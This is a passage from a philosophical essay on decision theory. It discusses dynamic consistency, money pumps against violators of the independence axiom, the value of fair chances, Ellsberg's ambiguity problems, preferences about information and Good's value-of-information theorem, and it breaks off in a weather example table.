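Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, matches each procedure with the premise of Hammond's theorem that it gives up, as shown in the last column. The conflict between sophisticated choice and reduction is the least obvious. In a direct choice between Gambles 3 and 4, Frieda would take Gamble 4. In the tree without the trader's fee, her two plans amount to the same two gambles, yet she settles for the plan that amounts to Gamble 3. She may still think that the other plan is worth as much as Gamble 4, but she doesn't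 believe that she would carry it out.

Sophisticated choosers are safe from a trader who sells them the same swap back and forth, but they can still be pumped on Gustafsson's definition. Sophisticated Frieda paid someone not to offer her a million, which leaves her 100 poorer, whatever happens, than if she had refused to pay and kept L. *On The Independence Axiom* nevertheless counts sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, because they never make a plan they will later abandon.

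Teddy Seidenfeld has defended such agents by arguing that the cheaper course isn't open to them, since they know they would swap. Thoma finds this unsatisfying, because that course is closed to Frieda only if she chooses in the sophisticated way. If rationality doesn't require her to choose that way, she can't use it as an excuse for the loss.

### Machina on risks already borne

Lotito retells Howard Raiffa's version of the Allais problem, which shows why tree separability is appealing. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, and a white ball gives the agent a choice between a million and L. At 8.55 the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white. It draws at 9.00 and chooses at 9.05. Would its choice after a white ball depend on what the orange prize was? Would its announcement differ from its choice? Anyone who answers no to both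 questions, as is tempting, can't have Allais's preferences.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers yes to the first question. Tree separability requires the agent to treat what is left of the tree at 9.05 as a new problem. An expected utility maximiser can safely do this, because the value it puts on one branch never depended on the other branches. The value that an agent with Allais's preferences puts on a branch did depend on the others, so insisting that it forget the orange balls once they are out of play assumes that its preferences are separable, which is the point at issue.

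Machina's alternative is to keep the whole lottery in view. Let V be the function by which Frieda values lotteries. Under tree separability, she compares V(1 million) with V(L) at the second square. On Machina's proposal, she compares

V(0.11 × [1 million] + 0.89 × [nothing]) with V(0.11 × L + 0.89 × [nothing]).

These are the values of Gambles 3 and 4, so she still prefers to keep L. In a passage Thoma quotes, Machina writes that such an agent regards the past risk as "consumed (or 'borne'), rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant".

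Meals work this way. Someone who had curry for lunch may not want it again for dinner, and nobody would tell them to choose dinner as if they had skipped lunch. But the comparison gives Machina only limited support, because lunch affects how dinner will taste, while an orange ball that stayed in the urn doesn't affect what a million will buy. The only thing Frieda might have consumed is the experience of having run a risk, and she would need to explain why that makes L more attractive now.

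Thoma raises a further difficulty for the view that risks that are over still matter to Frieda in their own right. On that view, the shape of a gamble is one of her ends, not just a means to money. But someone might want safety so much that they prefer a safe option to one that would pay more whatever happened. If attitudes to gambles are ends, and ends are beyond criticism, we can't call this person irrational for choosing an option that is sure to pay less. Allais himself thought that rationality rules out such choices. A defender of Machina could add dominance as a separate requirement, but would then have to explain why some attitudes to gambles are open to criticism when Frieda's is not.

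Machina's agent also has to decide which past risks belong to the present problem, and the idea of consumed risk doesn't settle that. Frieda was very unlikely to receive such a ticket, and she has come through many other risks. If all of them still count, even an offer of a sure million is, seen from last year, a tiny chance of a million. Gamble 2 is then a slightly smaller chance of at least a million, with some chance of five million. Someone who reasons about small chances as Allais did should prefer Gamble 2, so the preference for certainty would hardly ever apply.

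So Machina is right that tree separability isn't a neutral assumption, and that an agent with Allais's preferences has no reason to grant it at the outset. This puts the burden of proof on the axiom's defenders, but it doesn't yet give Frieda a reason to keep L.

### Keeping to a plan

McClennen's theory has a natural starting point, because a plan begins when the agent adopts it. As Lotito explains, McClennen distinguishes three ways of evaluating the options at a later square. The agent can judge them as they look from that square, as continuations of the plans that were open at the start, or as if the tree began at that square, with no past. Tree separability requires the judgement from the square to match the judgement of a tree with no past, and dynamic consistency requires it to match the judgement of the original plans. These requirements conflict for Frieda, and a resolute agent sticks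 to its judgement of the original plans.

Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as equivalent because they make the same choices, but they make them for different reasons. Machina's Frieda keeps L because she still prefers it when she takes the past risk into account. McClennen's Frieda keeps L because she resolved to, though she may admit that she would rather have the million.

McClennen's case for doing this is pragmatic. Resolute Frieda ends up 100 ahead of sophisticated Frieda, whatever happens. If the complaint against people who violate independence is that they lose money for nothing, it doesn't apply to resolute Frieda, even though she hasn't adopted expected utility theory.

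*On The Independence Axiom* offers a more practical example of resoluteness, from the work of the physicist Ole Peters and collaborators on ergodicity economics. Their agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when each bet multiplies its wealth, and expected wealth when each bet adds a fixed amount. The essay argues that this agent violates independence because its utility function depends on the process it is in, and that it can't be pumped because it commits to one strategy for the whole process. But within either process, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser and obeys independence. It has no temptation to resist at later squares, so we learn little from it about whether Frieda could rationally resist hers.

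### Acting against a preference or changing it

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps. In the simplest account, an agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational, because an agent's all-things-considered preferences already reflect everything it cares about. If Frieda prefers the million at the second square, nothing she cares about gives her a reason to keep L. She might say that her plan got her something better than she would have had without it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer relevant, since abandoning the plan now would get her the million, which she prefers.

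On another account, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so Frieda really does want L when the time comes. This would protect her from the trader. But in Gustafsson's phrase, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments," since needing new preferences to be safe looks like a concession that there was something wrong with the old ones.

Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is an action, so the decision tree should include it as an option. We can then attach a cost to it. If changing her preferences costs Frieda 200 and buying off the trader costs 100, she will pay the trader. The same objection applies to the idea that adopting a plan makes an agent unable to depart from it. That idea is also hard to reconcile with the fact that people who have made plans generally feel able to break them.

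The point about costs is a good objection to any resolve that takes a special act, such as swallowing a pill. It is less convincing against someone who habitually does what she has decided to do, because there is no separate act to charge for.

Two other accounts appeal to a preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson argues that if Frieda has this preference, it belongs among her ordinary preferences, and the descriptions of the outcomes should include whether she kept to her plan. At the second square she then chooses between "L, as planned" and "a million, contrary to plan". This again redescribes the outcomes, and Gustafsson rejects it because merely having made a plan gives her no reason to care about keeping to it. Nor should she care about having been pumped, since by the second square any chance she had to do better earlier is a sunk cost.

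On the remaining, more modest account, agents should keep to their plans unless they prefer not to. This can't help Frieda, because she prefers taking the million to keeping her plan, but it may help agents with no preference either way.

### A preference for the whole plan

A supporter of McClennen can deny that Frieda must either defy her preferences or change them. On this view, she always preferred one whole plan to another. Her preference for a million over L concerned a different situation, in which nothing else could ever have happened. Keeping L therefore neither defies her preferences nor requires them to change.

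Part of Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to this reply. Gustafsson argues that when people who value their plans for their own sake adopt a plan, they already prefer to deviate from it, leaving the plan itself aside. This is true of people with circular preferences. If the dean's recruit resolves to remain a full professor, and could become an assistant professor at the last square, they already prefer the assistant professorship when they make the resolution. But it isn't true of Frieda. At the start, she preferred keeping L at the second square to swapping it there, so her plan reflects a preference about that choice and not just a decision.

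Gustafsson also treats the plan of refusing every offer in two ways that are in tension. To show that the agent has been exploited, Gustafsson counts the plan as available to them. But if the agent objects to being exploited, Gustafsson replies that they could already predict at the first square that they wouldn't follow the plan, and so should treat its benefits as lost. Gustafsson can say that the agent's own preferences make the plan unavailable, but that is true only if carrying it out would be irrational, which resolute choosers deny.

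Thoma's doubt about judging the agent by two standards at once leads to a more general argument for letting Frieda keep L. If her ends include getting whichever gamble she prefers at the time, paying the trader is no mistake. To criticise the loss, we have to say that only outcomes matter, and by that standard paying 100 for nothing is clearly a mistake. But then Frieda no longer has to follow her preferences between gambles, because they only reflect more or less cautious ways of pursuing the same outcomes.

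Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants nothing but cookies and must choose between 40 cookies and a 50% chance of 100. Neither option obviously serves that desire better, so he may rationally take either. In the same way, if Frieda cares only about money, taking a million for certain and taking a 10/11 chance of five million are both reasonable ways to pursue it. She may therefore keep L even though she would rather swap.

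This is easier to defend than resisting temptation. In a case Hammond described in 1976, someone would like to try an addictive drug and stop before it does any harm. They would rather never start than become an addict, but they know that once they start they will prefer to go on. A naive person becomes an addict, and a sophisticated one never tries the drug. A resolute person tries it and stops, but stopping means rejecting the outcome they have come to prefer. Frieda has to take a gamble she likes less, but her ranking of the possible prizes stays the same.

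Gustafsson would object that Frieda's preference for the million already reflects everything she cares about, including how she feels about risk. If so, the preference does have authority, and she has something to lose by overriding it. Thoma's defence therefore suits people who see caution as a way of pursuing their goals better than it suits people who want security for its own sake. Some people who make Allais's choices seem to be in the second group.

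The defence also doesn't give Frieda a reason to keep L. Once she has refused the fee, she can swap at the second square without incurring the sure loss. Naive Frieda does this, and nobody makes any money out of her. But the defence may only need to show that Frieda is permitted to keep L. Gustafsson's argument requires that her preferences force her to pay the trader, and they don't if she may keep L and can count on herself to do so.

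She may not be able to count on herself to follow the plan. At the second square she will be offered a million, which she prefers to L, with no penalty for taking it. A sensible person in her position would expect to take it unless she still had some reason to choose L. It is therefore not enough to reply that she once preferred the whole plan. Anyone who gives this reply must also identify something about the plan that still matters after the draw and that a person choosing between a million and L from scratch would not have to consider.

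### Reasons that last until the later choice

Bradley and Stefánsson apply a test of this kind in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, asking whether the consideration that made a plan attractive is still present when the time comes to carry it out. If it is, even an agent that chooses only what is best at that moment will keep to the plan. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this wise choice. It combines foresight with resoluteness and requires no special willpower. Sen's three kinds of reason give very different results on this test.

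Psychological reasons last as long as the feelings do. The person waiting for a letter, who is still disappointed in the evening, doesn't have to resolve anything. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, argues that on Hume's view a feeling such as regret can't be called reasonable or unreasonable, so we couldn't object that a wiser person would have cheered up. But some feelings end with the draw. Suppose Frieda planned to keep L because dreaming about five million made the wait more enjoyable. When the trader arrives with the million, the wait is over, so she has no more reason to keep L than someone who has just walked in.

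Informational reasons are more easily lost, because later choices usually come after the agent has learned something. Bradley and Stefánsson show this with Ellsberg's urn, where many people would rather bet on red than on black because only red has a known chance, one third. Suppose they learn before betting that the ball is not yellow. If all 60 other balls are black, the chance of red is still one third. If all 60 are yellow, it is 1. The bet on red no longer has known odds, so people have lost that reason to choose it. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that keeping to the plan would mean ignoring relevant information. They think people who prefer known odds should give up reduction instead, because a bet placed after learning something differs from one placed without that knowledge.

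Frieda's own reason is no better. She planned to keep L because she would probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for the larger prize. At the second square, she can have a million for certain, and keeping L would mean risking it because of odds that no longer apply. Of all the reasons for violating independence, a concern with the overall shape of a risk depends most on Machina's claim that risks already borne still count.

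Reasons of agency are in a much stronger position. The doctor with one dose tosses a coin because they don't want to be the one who picks which child lives. Suppose the coin favours the second child. The doctor could still give the dose to the first, but that would mean picking. So the doctor's reason for tossing the coin is an equally strong reason to follow the result when handing over the dose.

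## Fairness and the value of chances

A doctor who tosses a coin to avoid choosing between two patients has still avoided choosing after the coin lands. A doctor who tosses it to be fair to the patients needs a different explanation, because the loser ends up with nothing, just like someone who never had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a chance of getting something is valuable in itself, even to a person who doesn't get it. They use this idea to defend preferences for fair lotteries and for known odds, two well-known violations of expected utility theory.

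### One good and two people

The standard example comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Someone has an indivisible good to give to one of two people, whom we can call Abby and Ben. They deserve it equally and would benefit from it equally. Many people would rather toss a fair coin than give it directly to either, since only the toss gives both a chance. The table shows who gets the good.

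| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | Abby | Abby |
| Give it to Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Toss the coin | Abby | Ben |

If the giver doesn't mind which of them gets it, every cell is as good as every other. According to a principle called state dominance, two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world. The toss matches the other options in both columns, so it can't be better than either. Independence gives the same result. Let A mean that Abby gets the good and B that Ben does. Since A ∼ B, mixing each equally with A gives

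A = ½A + ½A ∼ ½B + ½A,

and the right side is the toss.

State dominance is much weaker than independence. Allais's choices don't violate state dominance, because in both of his pairs each gamble pays more in one column and less in another. So anyone who prefers the toss must reject a principle that someone who makes Allais's choices can keep. Diamond was arguing against the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 utilitarian theory counts all three options as equally good.

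The conflict with independence doesn't depend on the tie between Abby and Ben. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) imagine someone who likes a split of 8 for themselves and 5 for another person at least as much as 7 each. Suppose a fair coin toss will give this person 1,000 and the other person nothing on heads, and one of the two splits on tails. They might then prefer 7 each on tails, to make up a little for what happens on heads. This preference violates even a version of independence that applies only to fair coins. Fudenberg and Levine point out that five leading economic models of fairness rule it out when they are extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

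### The mother who won't toss again

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story of Machina's in which a mother has a single treat for her children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child, and Abby wins the toss. Ben then points out that, given their mother's own preferences, she would do better to toss again. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

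Ben is right if tree separability holds. His mother can still give the treat to Abby, give it to Ben or toss a coin, the same options she had at the start, when she preferred to toss. If only what can still happen matters, she should toss again, and whoever loses the next toss can repeat the argument, so she will never hand over the treat. To refuse, she has to count the fact that Ben already had his chance. Few people would call her irrational for that, so her case is a much more appealing objection to tree separability than the case of someone who holds on to a gamble because of risks that have passed.

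Bradley and Stefánsson object that a second toss would make the chances unequal. If the mother hands over the treat when Ben wins but tosses again when Abby wins, Abby's overall chance is only ½ × ½ = ¼, and Ben's is ¾. This is a good answer to a loser who wants special treatment, but it doesn't rule out always tossing twice and counting only the second toss, which gives both children an even chance. Under that rule, though, the first toss has no effect, and Ben's question comes up again after the second. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention Ittay Nissan-Rozen's explanation that once Abby has won, the treat is hers and Ben has no claim to it.

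Many people seem to side with Ben, though. Subjects in an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues helped decide which of two poor Kenyan families would receive $10. A computer had already divided ten of the 20 lottery tickets between the families, usually unevenly, and the subjects divided the other ten. If the computer had given all of its tickets to one family, a typical subject would give the other ten to the second family, making the odds even. Some subjects then learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs and could divide those ten again. Most commonly, subjects equalised the overall odds at first and then switched to an even split of the remaining tickets. In this example, the switch gives the first family a 50% chance through the computer's tickets and a 25% chance through the subject's, or 75% overall.

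Many subjects made the same choice when they had to plan for that event in advance, so switching wasn't just a failure to think ahead. When subjects could commit to their original division, about 40% preferred to do so and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to treat people equally at each point, whatever has happened before. The mother would have to toss again under that rule, so her answer is less obviously common sense than it sounds. But she gives her children the even chances she intended, while the subjects who switched undid the even chances they had just created.

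### A half chance worth more than half the good

Bradley and Stefánsson define a person's chance of getting a good as the objective probability that they will get it, not how strongly anyone believes they will. They hypothesize that people may value such chances for their own sake, and that chances have diminishing returns. Going from no chance to a 50% chance is then worth more than going from a 50% chance to certainty, so a 50% chance is worth more than half as much as certainty.

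Let v(p) be the value of giving someone a chance p of the good, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. v can be any curve that gets flatter as p increases. If v(p) is the square root of p, a half chance is worth about 0.71. Adding the values of Abby's and Ben's chances gives the following totals.

| | Abby's chance | Ben's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
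| Toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ | 1.41 |
| Toss a coin loaded 90 to 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

If the value of a chance were its probability times the value of the good, every total would be 1. Diamond's preference therefore follows from diminishing returns, and is a preference for sharing out chances equally. Bradley and Stefánsson claim that rationality permits this preference, but they don't think rationality requires it.

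Fairness can't depend only on each person's chances. Fudenberg and Levine compare a coin toss in which two people both win or both lose with a toss in which exactly one of them wins. Each person has a one-half chance of winning either way, but many people might prefer the first toss.

### Known odds in Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) also describes a simpler problem than the urn with 30 red balls. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but whichever it is, they would rather draw from Urn II. No probabilities fit this pattern, because if red is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, black must be less likely.

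Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about how good their information is as well as how likely they think each result is. Information is ambiguous if it is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Letting people see a small, evenly split sample from Urn I made them only slightly less reluctant to bet on it.

Many of the people who violated the axioms stood by their answers. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey, who helped identify the independence axiom, violated Savage's axioms cheerfully. Savage had corrected his answer to Allais's problem but stuck to his violation in this one, and Ellsberg admitted he was reluctant to test him again. Others, including Samuelson, obeyed the axioms.

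Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference for known odds with the same hypothesis. Suppose for simplicity that Urn I is either all red or all black, and that the two are equally likely. A bet on red from Urn I then has a chance of winning of either 1 or 0, so its average value is ½. The same bet on Urn II is certain to have a ½ chance of winning, which is worth 0.71 on the square-root curve.

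Tossing a coin brings out the parallel with Diamond's case. Suppose someone bets on Urn I, choosing red if the coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. If the urn holds r red balls, their chance of winning is

½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100 = ½,

whatever r is. Someone who wants known odds will therefore prefer tossing to betting directly on either colour, even though they don't care which colour they bet on. This violates event dominance, a stronger principle than state dominance. It requires anyone who would be indifferent between two options whichever event occurred to be indifferent between them overall. Once the coin has landed, tossing amounts to a bet on red or a bet on black, and this person likes those bets equally. (Bradley and Stefánsson make the point with a different pair of urns, but their sums work only if one coin picks the urn and another picks the colour.)

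The hypothesis also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's other problem, where an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. We can illustrate this with the square-root curve again, assuming that the 60 are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability.

| Bet | Chance if the 60 are black | Chance if the 60 are yellow | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
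| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.79 |

The average chance of winning is 1/3 for each single-colour bet and 2/3 for each two-colour bet. Someone who valued chances in proportion to their size would be indifferent within each pair. If each increase in the chance of winning adds less value than the last, they would prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

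### Following the coin

To examine how a concern for fair chances works over time, Bradley and Stefánsson add a third person, here called Carla. The giver can give the good to Carla or toss a coin between Abby and Ben. Tossing the coin reduces the good by a small amount, ε. After the coin lands, the giver can give the good to the winner or to Carla.

```
○──heads──□──follow──── Abby gets 1 − ε
│         └──override── Carla gets 1
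└──tails──□──follow──── Ben gets 1 − ε
          └──override── Carla gets 1
```

State dominance favours giving the good to Carla, who gets more out of it than the winner would, however the coin lands. But on the square-root curve, tossing and following the coin is worth 1.41 × (1 − ε), which is more than 1 as long as ε is below about 0.29. (A draw among all three would be fairer still, but it isn't on offer.)

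Once the coin has landed, the chances seem to be over, leaving only a choice between 1 and 1 − ε. A giver who looks only at the current choice tosses the coin and then gives the good to Carla whatever the result. A giver who foresees this won't toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conclusion is too pessimistic, because people regularly use coin tosses to treat each other fairly, even though they could always ignore the result.

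They argue that Abby and Ben both benefit from having had a chance, and that a giver who overrides the coin destroys this benefit. The past benefit depends on this later choice, odd as that sounds, because the toss gives Abby and Ben fair, even chances only if the giver is going to follow it. If the giver was always going to choose Carla, nobody else ever had a chance.

This gives the giver a reason at the later choice that someone choosing between Abby and Carla from scratch wouldn't have. The giver rejects tree separability, keeps reduction and carries out the original plan without having to act against any preference or pay someone to remove the option of choosing Carla. Of all the agents that violate independence, this one has the best answer to the money pump.

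We could also include the chances in the outcomes, so that following the coin leads to "Abby gets the good after a fair toss". Tree separability then holds, at least formally. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that we must describe the one-step choice in the same way, or reduction will fail. Under those descriptions, preferring the toss no longer violates state dominance.

### News that changes the odds

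The preference for known odds doesn't persist in the same way. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version of the urn with 30 red balls, the agent first learns whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent chooses between red and black. The table shows how the news changes the chances, first if the other 60 balls are all black and then if they are all yellow.

| Bet | Chances before the news | Chances after "not yellow" |
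|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 or 1/3 | 1/3 or 1 |
| Black | 2/3 or 0 | 2/3 or 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 or 2/3 | 2/3 or 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 or 1 | 1/3 or 1 |

After the news, "red" and "red or yellow" offer the same chances, and so do "black" and "black or yellow". The odds of the two bets that had known odds are no longer known.

If the all-black and all-yellow cases were equally likely before, the news also makes the all-black case three times as likely as the all-yellow one. On the square-root curve, the red bets are worth about 0.68 and the black bets about 0.61, so the agent bets on red in both problems. If it can foresee this, it will plan to bet on red from the start. Yet in a one-step choice it would take "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

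This is the violation of reduction that Bradley and Stefánsson defend, since only someone who bets before the news knows their odds. The agent never abandons a plan, but this consistency doesn't guarantee that it avoids losses. It would rather bet before it hears the news and may pay to do so, which raises the question of whether avoiding information can be rational. After the toss, the giver who follows the coin has no such problem, because the reason for following it still holds.

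### Comparing Allais's choices

Allais's chooser cares more about raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% than about raising it from 10% to 11%. Diminishing returns don't explain this, because they would make the last percentage point worth the least. Bradley and Stefánsson turn instead to the familiar explanations that the chooser may want to avoid regret, or may think that eliminating a risk is worth more than reducing a larger one by the same amount.

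Either way, they conclude that Allais's chooser should give up reduction, like the agent that prefers known odds. At the square in Allais's decision tree, the chooser can take a sure million whether the common part was a million or nothing. Taking it eliminates both the risk and the possibility of regret in either case. So the chooser should plan to take the million in both versions, although in a one-step choice they would prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

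Frieda, who prefers a sure million to L, fits this description. But Bradley and Stefánsson add that someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should prefer to choose after the draw. If they are right, Frieda shouldn't have paid the trader to withhold the million, because the offer lets her secure it. Their account fits Buchak's cautious agent less well, because that agent prefers L to a million once the 89% branch is gone. Its attitude to risk therefore can't simply be a wish for certainty whenever it is available.

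### A parent with one car to give

Many defenders of independence respond to Diamond's case by saying that a fair procedure is part of the outcome. Two essays on LessWrong make this reply with the example of a parent with two children and one car to give. *VNM expected utility theory* (Academian, 2010) labels the outcomes S, in which the son gets the car, and D, in which the daughter does. The parent is indifferent between them but would rather toss a coin. Academian's "most natural fix" is to add the outcomes S′ and D′, in which the son or the daughter gets the car through a coin toss. The toss is then ½S′ + ½D′, and independence allows the parent to prefer it to both S and D.

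Academian admits that this fix makes it harder to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. The essay therefore offers another reply, which treats the axioms as rules for strong preferences only. If giving the car away is all that is at stake, the parent may prefer the toss but must not accept, for the sake of fairness, a 2% risk that neither child gets the car. Fairness is then only a tie-breaker. But the giver who gives up ε to toss between Abby and Ben is doing more than breaking a tie, and it hardly seems irrational for a parent to accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing the car in order to be fair.

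In *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be as happy to let the children's "crazy old kindergarten teacher" say which of them behaved better as to flip a coin, if the parent thought both answers equally likely. A parent who says no cares about more than each child's probability of getting the car. Whatever else matters, such as the fact that a coin decided, must be part of the outcome. But Fallenstein denies that the chance itself can be part of the outcome, because the 50% probability describes what the parent believes. It isn't a feature of the world, so nobody can try to bring it about.

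Bradley and Stefánsson disagree, because they treat chances as objective features of the situation. Their view also explains what is wrong with asking the teacher. If she has already made up her mind, one child has a chance of 1 and the other has none, whatever the parent believes. A coin that has already landed under a cup is a harder case for their view. The result is just as fixed as the teacher's opinion, but most people would probably think it fair to use the coin if nobody had looked. This suggests that people may care more about using a procedure that favours neither child than about objective chances.

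For a fair coin, including the procedure in the description of the outcome makes no difference to what the parent should do. If "the son gets the car after even chances" and "the daughter gets the car after even chances" each have a utility of 1.41, and giving the car directly has a utility of 1, expected utility theory ranks the options the same way as a theory that assigns value to chances. Bradley and Stefánsson see no need to decide whether we should give up state dominance or describe the outcomes more fully.

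A loaded coin shows why the description of the outcomes matters. If S′ and D′ record only that a coin decided, and the parent is indifferent between them, then a coin loaded 90 to 10 is as good as a fair one. To avoid that result, a defender has to include the odds in each outcome. But an outcome that includes even chances can only occur in a lottery that gives the children even chances, so independence no longer constrains how the parent divides the chances. The defender saves the axiom in this way, and agrees with Bradley and Stefánsson about what to do. Fallenstein disagrees with them more substantially, denying that a parent could aim at chances.

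The preference for known odds is harder to defend by redescribing the outcomes. On Broome's principle, "winning $100 at known odds" and "winning $100 at unknown odds" are different outcomes only if the difference could justify a preference. In the treat case, the mother can justify herself to Ben by pointing out that he had the same chance as his sister. In the urn case, nobody else has a claim to a chance, and the $100 buys the same things whichever urn it came from.

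## Preferences about what one will know

Some people turn down news because they don't want to live with knowing it. This wish for ignorance is one of the considerations Sen called informational, and it may be a reason to depart from expected utility theory. It differs from the motive of someone who wants to bet at known odds, who may turn down news that would make the odds unknown but doesn't mind the news itself. Critics of people who violate independence argue that violators will sometimes refuse free news even when they have nothing against knowing it, and that this counts against their preferences.

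### Results that the chooser never learns

Huntington's disease is an incurable disorder of the nervous system that greatly shortens life. Symptoms usually begin in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. *The value of useless information* (Alaoui, 2008) reports that people at risk usually refuse the test that would show whether they carry the gene. Parents, including those who have taken the test themselves, are even less willing to have an unborn child tested.

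People who decline their own test will find out eventually if they have the disease, so they are mainly choosing when to learn. Parents who decline a prenatal test may never find out, because they may die before their child has any symptoms. (The refusals have other causes too. The prenatal test carries a small risk of miscarriage, and some parents worry that others would treat the child differently.)

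David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 theory gives up reduction, so an agent can care about when it learns a result as well as how likely the result is. The theory applies independence separately at each date. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger 2010) also gives up expected utility. Experiments suggest that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually, and Dillenberger connects a preference for learning everything at once with Allais-type choices.

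For parents who may never learn the result, Alaoui (2012), in a later version of *The value of useless information*, adds a new kind of prize, the unresolved lottery. Someone who receives an unresolved lottery knows its probabilities but never sees its outcome. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent has a utility function u for outcomes it will observe and another, v, for lotteries it won't see resolved. To value an unresolved lottery, it uses v to find the known outcome c that is exactly as good, and then takes u(c):

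v(c) = Σ pᵢv(zᵢ).

Suppose that 0 stands for an affected child, 100 for an unaffected one, and the numbers in between for milder conditions. Let u(z) = √z and v(z) = z. If the parents take the test, they have an even chance of u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 10, for an expected utility of 5. If they decline, the unresolved lottery is as good as a known outcome of 50, which has a utility of u(50) ≈ 7.1. They decline because they are more averse to risk when they will see the result.

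Alaoui applies the theory to an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. Participants could take 6 for themselves and leave another person 1, or take 5 and leave the other person 5. When they knew both people's payoffs, 14 of 19 chose the equal split. In another version, a coin toss had already decided which option gave the other person 5 and which gave them 1, and participants could look at the result for free. Fourteen of 32 didn't look, and 12 of those 14 took the 6. This fits a preference for not knowing, but it also fits a wish to avoid responsibility, since anyone who looked might have felt obliged to give up the extra money.

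### What happens to independence

Alaoui keeps independence for lotteries whose prizes can be either observed outcomes or unresolved lotteries. The agent receives only one of these prizes, so the usual argument that prizes in a lottery can't complement each other still applies. The agent gives up reduction instead. Parents who take the test and parents who decline it value their situations differently, even though they face the same probabilities of having an affected child.

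In the simplest version of the theory, independence also holds among unresolved lotteries. Alaoui drops this requirement in the general version because of cases like this one. A donor can give a charity one of three tickets and will never learn what it won. One pays 400 for certain, another gives an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, and the third gives equal chances of 1,000, 400 and nothing. The donor may like the even chance better than the sure 400, because they can hope that the charity got 1,000, and may like the three-way ticket best because it seems less risky than the even chance. But the three-way ticket is a mixture of the other two, with weights of one third on the sure 400 and two thirds on the even chance, so the donor prefers a mixture to both of its parts, like the doctor who preferred a coin toss to choosing either child. To allow this, Alaoui values unresolved lotteries with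 a formula of the same form as Buchak's, which weights probabilities.

Alaoui argued in 2008 that adding "known" or "unknown" to the description of each outcome doesn't work as a defence of the standard theory. If parents are certain that their child is unaffected, seeing the test result makes no difference to them, so "unaffected, known" and "unaffected, unknown" must have the same utility. The same is true of "affected". Independence then implies that an even chance of the two known outcomes is exactly as good as an even chance of the two unknown ones, so the parents should be indifferent to the test.

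This argument overlooks that parents who don't know their child is affected can still hope. "Affected, while the parents still hope" is a better outcome for them than "affected, and the parents know", and a defender can give it a higher utility. As with disappointment, the drawback is that the theory then needs preferences over lotteries that nobody could face, because nobody can be certain of an outcome and still be in doubt about it.

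A wish not to know is a better reason to give up reduction, or to describe outcomes more fully, than to give up independence. The donor with three tickets violates independence, but because of hope and caution about the charity's prospects. The donor has no choice about whether to learn the result.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser, which obeys independence, never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. The objection to violating independence starts from this theorem. Good's three-page note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race, when a probability based on the jockey alone is just as correct relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces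 the idea behind the theorem back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Suppose that the observation has several possible results. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for all the results, so the best it can get is

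maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result, which gives it

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

If looking is free, an agent's expected utility from looking before it chooses can't be lower than from choosing without looking, because after looking it can still pick the act it would have picked anyway. It is higher unless a single act is best for every result the agent might see.

An example in Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. Someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely must decide whether to go out. The table shows the utilities.

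| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
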